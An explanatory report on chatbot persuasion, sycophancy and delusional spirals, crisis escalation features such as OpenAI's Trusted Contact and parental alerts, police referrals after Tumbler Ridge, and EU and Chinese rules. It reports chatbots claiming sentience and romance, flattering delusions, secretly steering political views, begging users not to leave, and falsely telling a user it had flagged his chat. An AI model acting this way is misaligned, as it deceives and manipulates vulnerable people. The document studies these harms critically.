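The difference between sympathy and agreement matters most to someone who is losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people whose false beliefs had grown as they talked to a chatbot. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

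These were real and clearly vulnerable people. But the researchers studied them because they had been through such spirals, and did not compare them with similar people who hadn't. So the logs show what chatbots said to people in trouble, but not whether the declarations of love made the delusions worse.

One might hope that a warning about flattery would be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests this with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user, who changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes:

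new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer is spying on her through her phone. She assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if this is true than if it is false. She therefore doubles her odds each time it agrees, and after five agreements she puts the chance at 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still put the chance at 10%.

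In the simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, but some still did. They soon saw through constant flattery, but a chatbot that flattered them only some of the time could stay credible enough to mislead them. The simulated users reasoned perfectly, which people in psychosis do not, so a warning would probably protect real patients less. That is a good reason to change the chatbot's behaviour instead of relying on warnings.

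### How far chatbots can change minds

Chatbots can also change people's minds by open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions by about 14 percentage points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8 points. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

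Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as strongly linked to changes of opinion as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

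The strict definition of persuasion is hard to apply when a chatbot makes many claims quickly. Thirty-seven claims in 15 minutes look like reasons, but few people could examine them all, and someone who is exhausted or confused could examine even fewer. To respect such a person's judgment, a chatbot should give one or two true reasons at a time.

The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

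A persuasive chatbot has little influence if the subject never comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). They secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a natural opening arose. After eight weeks, this had shifted views by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

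The secret version of the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the topic mentioned. They still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants did and were less willing to keep using it.

Neither team set out to study vulnerable people. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had volunteered for online studies, and Velez and colleagues recruited ordinary voters. Both teams mainly measured opinions on policy, which are very different from decisions about medication or suicide. The small effect in the field experiment is reassuring about hidden political campaigns, but much less so about companion chatbots. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot every night talks mostly about their own life. If a company wanted that person to distrust their friends or renew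 a subscription, it would have a chance to influence them almost every night.

### What the EU and China forbid

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and exploitation since February 2, 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording on manipulation, and EPR, a European network of disability organisations, summarises the ban on exploitation.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
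|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
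| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

Every element has to be present. Distorting someone's behaviour is enough, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended it. That could matter for a model that learned from user ratings to manipulate people, although its maker might argue that a technique nobody designed is not "purposefully" manipulative.

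The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret both bans. Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on subliminal techniques applies even if people know about the technique but cannot resist it. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the guidelines also rule out using AI to trick website visitors into spending money.

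The harm requirement is hard to meet. A companion chatbot that begs a grieving widow to stay for another minute is manipulating her, but losing one minute is not significant harm. Her case would be stronger if months of such pleas had made her lose sleep and friends, since under the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate. The ban on exploitation would probably not help her, because it covers vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, not grief. The same gap affects an adult in a sudden suicidal crisis, since EU law generally counts only long-term impairments as disabilities.

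Article 8 of China's measures on humanlike AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, addresses dependence, but translations differ on what it bans. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or undermine users' real relationships, so excessive flattery alone would break the rule. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa instead has a single ban on catering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Under that version, a regulator would have to show both dependence and damage to relationships.

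Neither translation of the article defines dependency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, and an unhealthy pattern of submission. This description would exclude someone who merely looks forward to an evening chat.

Article 8 also forbids using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think this covers improper steering of purchases and investment advice. The article protects adults regardless of age or health and does not require the harm to be "significant". But the measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so an ordinary shopping assistant falls outside them. A separate article bars providers from obstructing a user's exit by prolonging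 the conversation, as the manipulative farewells do.

### What companies tell their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to pursue their own agenda with users, not to steer people by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts, and not to be sycophantic. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document lets Claude change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. By default, it should keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself.

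The constitution also contains two useful checks. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as a user might who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming.

These rules apply to all users and cover most of the harms described above, but training does not guarantee that a model follows them. They also do not bind the makers of companion apps, where De Freitas and colleagues found the manipulative farewells.

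### Urging someone to call for help

Suppose the man who lost his job and wrote to a chatbot after midnight says he doesn't want to call anyone. A good chatbot would press him a little, perhaps by mentioning the sister he spoke of earlier. It would be trying to change a decision he has stated clearly, at a time when his judgment is poor, partly by appealing to his feelings. Described this way, its behavior sounds much like what the rules forbid.

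One answer is to judge influence by its aim. The chatbot is trying to keep the man alive, while a companion that begs him to stay online does so to increase its maker's revenue. Judging by aim matches most people's intuitions, but good aims are easy to claim. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, so it is poor evidence of a good aim. Judging by aim would also allow a well-meant lie, such as telling the man that his sister is already on her way. The lie might get him through the next hour, but when nobody arrived he would have good reason not to trust the chatbot again.

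Judging persuasion by its means rules out that lie. The chatbot may say, "I'd like you to call 988, because a person can do things tonight that I can't." That is true and open about its purpose, and the man can refuse. The chatbot may also mention his sister if he has said that she would want to know, because her concern for him is a real reason to call. "If you loved her, you'd call" uses the same relationship to shame him. This test has a weakness, because honest means can serve a bad purpose. The chatbot could offer the man a paid subscription while he is desperate without lying to him or threatening him. The test rules out that offer only if the timing counts as part of the means, as it should.

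The remaining test is whether the user would later endorse the influence. A man who recovers may well be grateful that the chatbot pressed him. This test takes his own values seriously, but the chatbot has to act before anyone knows whether he will approve. The influence may also cause the approval. Someone dependent on a companion chatbot may approve of its every plea to stay, and someone with a delusion may be grateful that the chatbot agreed when no one else did.

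| Message | Judged by aim | Judged by means | Judged by later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please call 988. I can help you with the first sentence." | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| "Your sister is on her way" (untrue) | Acceptable | Wrong | Uncertain |
| "Please don't log off, I need you" | Wrong, though the company may claim to be easing loneliness | Wrong | A dependent user may approve |
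| A truthful sales offer during a crisis | Wrong | Wrong if timing counts | Probably wrong |
| "You're right, the neighbours can hear your thoughts" | Acceptable if the aim is to comfort | Wrong | Wrong after recovery, but not before |

Rules for conversations work best when they limit the means of persuasion, because a reviewer can check most of them against the transcript. The aim of persuasion is easier to judge in a company than in a model. A regulator can find out whether managers reward staff for longer sessions, or whether the company times its sales offers by users' moods. Asking whether users later endorse how they were persuaded is most useful for revising the rules. A company could ask people a month after a crisis which messages helped and which felt like pressure, and it should include people who have since stopped using the product. Users could also decide, while they are well,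 how hard they want the chatbot to press them and whose names it may mention.

The chatbot can still plainly recommend that the man call, give one reason and ask what puts him off. If he dreads speaking, it can suggest a text message. If he is afraid that someone will send the police, it must not promise that nobody will, because that could be false. Once he has heard the reasons and answered them, saying the same things more forcefully becomes pressure, and the service has to decide whether to involve another person.

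## How a conversation reaches a human, and what that person can do

Suppose the man who lost his job has told a chatbot that he wants to die tonight and that he won't call a helpline. A counsellor, a company employee, his sister or the police could still find out, but at different times and in different detail, and only some of them could talk to him.

### Six ways to bring in a person

| Form | Who learns about the user | What that person can do | What it depends on |
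|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | Nobody, unless the user calls | Talk to the user | The user making the call |
| Warm handoff | A counsellor, while the first helper is still there | Take over without making the user start again | A counsellor being free at that moment |
| Human takeover | A person who replaces the AI in the chat | Question the user, judge the answers and stay | Trained staff on duty at that hour |
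| Review by company staff | An employee who reads the flagged chat | Dismiss the flag, close the account, alert or refer someone | A flag, and a reviewer who reads it in time |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Someone who knows the user | Phone, visit or take the user to hospital | An arrangement made before the crisis |
| Referral to police | Police officers | Find, question or detain the user | The company's criteria, and knowing who the user is |

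Showing a helpline number barely counts as escalation, because nobody learns that a user needs help unless the user calls. In a warm handoff, the chatbot might ask the user's permission to bring a crisis counsellor into the chat, then pass on a summary the user has approved and stay until the counsellor answers. In a human takeover, a person replaces the AI entirely and might keep the user talking until a relative arrives.

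Both methods need a trained person to be available at that moment and assume that the user wants to talk to one. Partnership on AI lists handoffs among the field's challenges, especially with users who prefer talking to an AI. Someone who chose a chatbot because it isn't a person may log off when a person appears.

Company reviewers read the chat without joining it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for users who may be planning violence. Trained staff read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a deeper investigation or ban the account, and the user can appeal. OpenAI does not mention reviewers writing to the user, so they may have no way to ask how the user is.

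Users also can't see whether any of this is happening, and a chatbot may mislead them about it. Fortune (2025) reports that a user named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. Such a claim can do more harm than saying nothing, because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. A company can reduce this risk by training the model never to claim that it has sent an alert, and by letting only the software that sends alerts tell users about them.

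### Trusted Contact, step by step

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began letting adults choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure. Suppose the man added his sister in his ChatGPT settings during the summer. She got an invitation explaining the role, and the feature would turn on only if she accepted within a week. He could name only one person, who had to be an adult. If she had declined, he could have asked someone else.

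Tonight an automated system detects that he is talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests how to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers decide the concern may be serious, his sister gets a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message tells her that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in with him and links to advice on difficult conversations. It includes no chat details or transcript.

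The one-hour target starts when the system flags the chat, which may be well after the danger begins. If he first writes about dying at 12:30 and the system flags the chat at 12:45, a reviewer who just meets the target will send the alert at about 1:45. His sister is asleep and doesn't read it until 6:30. For most of the night, the only part of Trusted Contact that can help him is the automatic notice, which may prompt him to call and wake her.

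That notice could also lead him to stop typing, which would leave the reviewer with less to judge, or to delete his sister from the settings, which OpenAI says users can do at any time. It is unclear from OpenAI's post whether deleting her would stop an alert already under review. Warning him still seems right, because he agreed to this arrangement and would have reason to feel betrayed by a secret message.

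Leaving out the transcript protects whatever else he told ChatGPT, perhaps about his debts or his sister. But without it, his sister can't tell whether he described a plan for tonight or made a bleak remark, so she will have to ask him. That is a reasonable tradeoff for most families. It would help if the alert included the date and time of the conversation, which wouldn't reveal anything he wrote.

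Trusted Contact does nothing for users who haven't named anyone, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. It also responds only to talk of self-harm. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England who became convinced that the chatbot Grok was alive. He stopped sleeping and talked erratically. His partner, who did not know what Grok was, thought he seemed drunk. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. He ended up in a psychiatric hospital.

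Jim's family were already worried and taking him from one hospital to another, but they did not know that the chatbot was part of the problem. The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak's research suggests that safeguards such as helplines catch acute moments, while delusions grow over long conversations in which the chatbot keeps agreeing. To help Jim's family, an alert would have had to respond to weeks of conversation, which requires monitoring the user much more closely than an alert about a single night does.

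### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, before Trusted Contact. To link their accounts, a parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies their parents.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert |
|---|---|---|
| User | An adult | A teenager aged 13 to 17 |
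| Who gets the alert | One adult whom the user chose | The parent or guardian with a linked account |
| Subjects | Self-harm | Suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders |
| Human review | Before every alert | Part of the process |
| What the recipient learns | The general reason, with advice on how to talk | The kind of danger, without access to the chats |
| Who can end it | The user or the contact | The teenager can unlink, but the parent finds out |

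Parental alerts cover more subjects, but they too must be set up in advance. Common Sense Media pointed out in an earlier report that they work only if parents know they exist, link the accounts and get their teenager's permission. Teenagers who most want to hide a problem from their parents have the strongest reason to refuse.

Teenagers also have less choice about who gets the alert. An adult who fears her father can name a friend instead, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent, who may be the person she fears.

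### The test that produced no alerts

*ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, includes the fullest test of these alerts. Its testers received no alerts on new accounts. They divided more than a dozen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, among four fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one injured herself, one restricted her food and one purged.

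The testers ran each conversation for a fixed time to find out how long it took to trigger an alert. The shortest lasted less than five minutes, and others lasted 15, 30 or 45 minutes. For two of the teenagers, the testers also ran hour-long conversations. Every conversation included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, and the testers made the disclosures more serious as the conversation went on. No parent's account received an alert, however long the conversation lasted.

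OpenAI disputes the result. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company also says that linking accounts can take several hours, according to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that it takes about three hours and has since added the requirement to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation.

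The institute does not say how many accounts had been linked for longer, and that number matters more than the total. The test is strong evidence that alerts on new accounts are unreliable if it was ten, but OpenAI's explanation could account for nearly all of the results if it was two. Even if all the accounts had been ready, a dozen conversations without an alert would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about one in four.

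OpenAI's explanation doesn't make the product look much better, because a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening will reasonably assume the alerts are on and may go to bed during the three hours when they are off. TechRepublic notes that the Family Online Safety Institute had already found that enforcement was delayed when it tested the earlier parental controls in November 2025.

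Slow linking does not explain the institute's longer tests as easily. Before the teen version launched, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, both within an hour of testing on the subject.

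The system sent only four alerts for 792 serious prompts, partly by design. A parent doesn't need a separate message for every sentence, and parents who get dozens may start ignoring them. The faster alerts after the launch are encouraging, but two are too few to show that the system improved. The more serious problem is that no alert gave the time of the conversation and none was repeated when the crisis continued. A mother who talks to her daughter after one alert may take a week without another to mean that the danger has passed.

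The institute also treated every missing alert as a failure, but an alert could endanger one of the teenagers it invented. Her mother is dead and she lives with an abusive father, who would presumably be the linked parent. Telling him that she has discussed suicide might put her in more danger. A human reviewer who has read the conversation could notice this and withhold the alert, which is a good reason to have human review. OpenAI would then need another adult to alert, but its parental controls do not let her name one.

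OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, so the institute probably didn't set out to embarrass the company. Independent testers should still repeat the experiment with accounts that have been linked for a full day.

### Services that call and services that show a message

Some smaller services contact a parent much faster. The institute reports that when its testers disclosed similar things to AI mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. A phone call is also more likely than an email to wake someone.

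The mental health chatbot Ash shows users crisis resources, but no person gets involved unless the user acts on them. Partnership on AI found that prominent companies use hotline referrals and grounding exercises, which don't alert anyone either. Anthropic has procedures for assessing suicide risks, but they apply only when someone reports a risk.

The apps that phone parents can do so more easily than ChatGPT could. An app for teenagers with mental health problems can ask for a parent's number at sign-up, and its users expect it to help keep them safe. Many ChatGPT users came for help with homework and would be very surprised if it phoned a parent. But OpenAI could offer phone calls to families that have already linked their accounts, at least for the most serious alerts.

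### The people who read the chats

OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material when people began losing touch with reality in long conversations with ChatGPT. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times.

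OpenAI now reviews conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who have to trawl through millions of messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI's posts on Trusted Contact and community safety don't include the number of reviewers or the share of cases they finish within the hour, so outsiders can't tell whether they usually meet that target.

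The backlog and the strain probably make each other worse. A reviewer who spends all day reading about despair and cannot reply to any of it is likely to tire and eventually leave. The queue then grows while the company trains a replacement. Tired reviewers may also start to dismiss ambiguous cases, which are the ones a company needs people for.

Users who try to reach a human themselves may not get an answer. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, describes creating an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and using OpenAI's EU reporting form to report harmful content from ChatGPT. It got no response to 19 of its 20 reports. The test was small and used a form for reporting content, not an emergency line, but a frightened child might not know the difference.

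Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people also read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. Their task is to improve future replies, so a contractor who reads a desperate message may not act on it.

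### How many reviewers a week of flags would need

A rough calculation shows why a small team falls behind. Suppose a classifier flags 2.35 million ChatGPT users a week, the figure worked out earlier for a billion users and a specificity of 99.9%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag:

2,350,000 flags × 5 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 196,000 hours

196,000 hours ÷ 40 hours per reviewer ≈ 4,900 full-time reviewers

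The estimate of 4,900 reviewers is low because it leaves no time for breaks, training, illness or a second opinion, and five minutes is short for reviewing a conversation that may go back months. It also assumes that flags arrive evenly. With shifts spread over the whole week, about 1,170 reviewers would be on duty at any moment, just enough for the average of 14,000 flags an hour. A queue would form in any busier hour. The company would need more staff, covering dozens of languages, to meet a one-hour target on a busy night.

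A more accurate classifier would reduce false alarms, but these account for less than half of the review work. Most of it comes from the number of people in distress. About 1.35 million of these flags are correct, and reading those alone would take roughly 2,800 reviewers.

The company can instead raise the score at which the classifier flags someone. In the table's hypothetical figures, each higher threshold cuts false alarms by 90% but misses more of the 1.5 million people assumed to be at risk. The sensitivities are invented, because no company has published real ones for ChatGPT.

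| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per week | Full-time reviewers | People at risk not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 99.9% | 2.35 million | 4,900 | 150,000 |
| Higher | 60% | 99.99% | 1.00 million | 2,100 | 600,000 |
| Much higher | 20% | 99.999% | 0.31 million | 650 | 1.2 million |

Moving from the first row to the second requires 2,800 fewer reviewers but leaves the conversations of another 450,000 people unread each week. The people at risk who are missed would mostly be those who hint, joke or use a private code, because a high score usually requires plain words. Some of them may be in more danger than people who state their feelings openly.

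A team of 100 could read 48,000 flags a week. Even if every flag came from someone at risk, the team would see only about 3% of the people at risk. Reading the most urgent flags first would be better than reading them in order of arrival, but the classifier would have to judge urgency, which is harder than recognising the subject of a conversation.

An opt-in system gives reviewers far fewer flags to read. If 1% of users named a trusted contact and the classifier flagged them as often as everyone else, reviewers would have 23,500 flags a week, enough work for about 49 people. People who sign up may well be at higher risk than average, but even ten times as many flags would need only 490 reviewers. A one-hour target is therefore plausible for Trusted Contact but unrealistic for every user a classifier might flag. The drawback is that when users haven't signed up, the system may detect that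 they are in danger and no one may read the flag.

The company could also have people review fewer kinds of decision. Software can show a helpline or ask a follow-up question without waiting for a reviewer, because a mistake does the user little harm. A trained person should spend five minutes on a decision to message a user's sister, and much longer on a decision to refer a user to the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

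In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break OpenAI's rules, and the company sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The banned account was hers. After the authorities released her name, OpenAI found a second account of hers that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

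O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not referred the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

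The system had flagged the right account, and people had read what it flagged. Under the company's rule, this was not enough for a referral. Better detection or more reviewers would not have changed the outcome under the same rule.

The ban may even have made the danger harder to see, because the user moved to another account that OpenAI did not connect with the first. Banning someone for violent talk stops ChatGPT from helping them through that account, but it also removes the company's best way to see what they are planning. If reviewers ban someone for this reason and decide not to tell anyone else, they should at least record why they made that decision.

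O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. OpenAI already had the banned account in its records, and its staff might have referred it in time if they had reread old cases under the new criteria, a possibility O'Leary does not address. Rereading past bans for violence would take much less work than reading new flags, because reviewers have already picked out the worrying accounts. A company should probably reread them whenever it loosens its criteria for referral.

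By OpenAI's own later standard, the decision not to refer the account to the police was wrong, though that is easier to see now that eight people have died. The reviewers presumably saw many other accounts whose owners wrote about violence and never hurt anyone, and a rule broad enough to catch every future attacker would send police to many harmless people. No one knows what the Canadian police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack.

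After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised direct contacts with the country's police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April 2026 it described an extra stage for cases that might involve serious real-world harm, in which investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk before deciding whether to call the police.

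These referrals concern danger to other people. OpenAI's August 2025 policy excluded self-harm cases, and the April criteria still mention only harm to others. Under these policies, OpenAI may refer a man to the police for threatening his neighbours, but if he is suicidal, it may instead alert a contact he has named, such as his sister.

### What the referral figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company disclosed little else. It did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many concerned threats to particular people. It also gave no figures for arrests or charges, for earlier quarters, or for the conversations that led to the referrals.

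Two hundred referrals in a quarter is slightly more than two a day, for a service with about a billion weekly users. That could mean that OpenAI is careful, that it misses most of the danger, or that very few users plan violence while talking to a chatbot, and it's impossible to tell which from the number alone. An increase from an earlier quarter wouldn't necessarily mean that users had become more violent, because looser criteria also produce more referrals.

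OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One covered a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other covered a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

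If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But it is an odd example to give for the third-quarter figure, because OpenAI apparently made the referral on June 20, 54 days before August 13 and before the quarter began.

The farmer's lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, treated the exchange as fiction or tried to talk him out of it. Leaving the transcript out of a message to a user's sister protects the user, but giving police only half of it in a criminal case may hurt the user and also hides what the company's own product said.

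OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. It is supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. The most useful addition would be a count of the people whom reviewers considered referring but did not, as with the holder of the Tumbler Ridge account, and some check on what happened afterwards.

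## What the law requires when a user is at risk

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time, whereas a law sets a minimum that companies must meet. The lightest legal duty is to maintain and publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide. Many laws also require the chatbot to refer the user to a crisis service. A stricter law requires the company to contact someone who knows the user, and the strictest would require it to bring a human into the conversation. China proposed that last duty in December 2025 and had dropped it by April.

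### China's draft: a person takes over

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released draft rules on humanlike AI services on December 27, 2025. Article 11 of the draft set out three levels of response. If a provider found that a user had extreme emotions or was addicted, it had to take "necessary measures". If it found a serious risk to the user's life, health or property, the chatbot had to send calming words based on a prepared template, encourage the user to seek help and offer ways to reach professionals. If the user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

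Under this draft, a member of staff would have taken over the conversation with the man who told a chatbot that he wanted to die tonight. The company might still have been unable to alert his sister, because the draft required providers to collect an emergency contact only from minors and elderly users, and he was 45.

### What changed in the final text

The regulator and four other government bodies published the final measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The table compares the draft with the final text, as given in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation.

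| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strongest response | The user explicitly proposes suicide, self-harm or something similarly extreme | The user clearly shows a threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major loss of property |
| What the provider must do in the conversation | Have a human take over | Intervene with necessary measures, such as suitable assistance |
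| Whom it must contact | Guardian or emergency contact | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must register a contact | Minors and elderly users | All users |
| Response to lesser distress | Calming words from a template and ways to reach professionals | Calming words and encouragement to seek help |
| What the provider's safety assessment covers | Human takeover, among other things | "Intervention management", among other things |

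The takeover no longer appears in either the duty or the list of things a provider must assess, so its removal is unlikely to have been a drafting error. Article 13 still requires providers to intervene, but a provider could argue that a well-written automatic reply counts as an intervention.

In other ways the final text protects more people. Every user now has to name someone to contact, and a threat to property can trigger a call for users of any age, whereas the draft required such a call only for elderly users. For example, an elderly man might tell his companion chatbot that he is about to send his savings to a widow he met online. If the provider recognises the fraud, it has to contact his daughter, even though he is in no danger of hurting himself.

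Article 13 leaves most of the practical questions open. The provider must make contact "promptly", but the article sets no specific deadline, does not require anyone to review the case first, and does not specify what the message may contain. Another article forbids giving users' conversations to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, which suggests a short alert like OpenAI's instead of a transcript. Article 13 also makes no exception for a guardian who is the source of the danger, such as an abusive father. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that regulators will have to keep working on how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy in practice.

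The regulator also rewrote a clause that had attracted less attention. The draft required a provider that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict or end that user's service, keep records and report to the authorities. The clause may have been aimed at dangerous users, but its wording could have covered a suicidal user, who would then have lost access to the chatbot and been reported to the government. The final version concerns major risks in the service itself and drops the duty to report, so users who fear the authorities have slightly less reason to keep quiet about suicidal thoughts.

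### Why the takeover may have gone

State media reported the measures at length without explaining the change. Economic Information Daily describes their aims and prohibitions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, who describes supportive replies for general risks and alerts to designated contacts for serious ones. The Xinhua article does not mention human takeover.

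Cost is the most plausible reason the regulator softened the takeover rule. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft rule as "striking and logistically complicated" and mentions the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger's sudden arrival could make a crisis worse. But Singer and Sheehan thought the heaviest burden on business was another clause, which required each user's separate consent before a company could train its models on their conversations. The final measures require that consent only for sensitive personal information. The regulator therefore softened both demands that Singer and Sheehan had identified as especially hard to meet, which fits their observation that it had spent three years making compliance easier so that Chinese AI companies could compete. This is still an inference, and Daum's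 objection may also have influenced the decision.

### Who is covered and what a violation costs

The measures cover only continuing emotional interaction, so they exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools that don't involve it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the measures probably don't apply to providers outside China.

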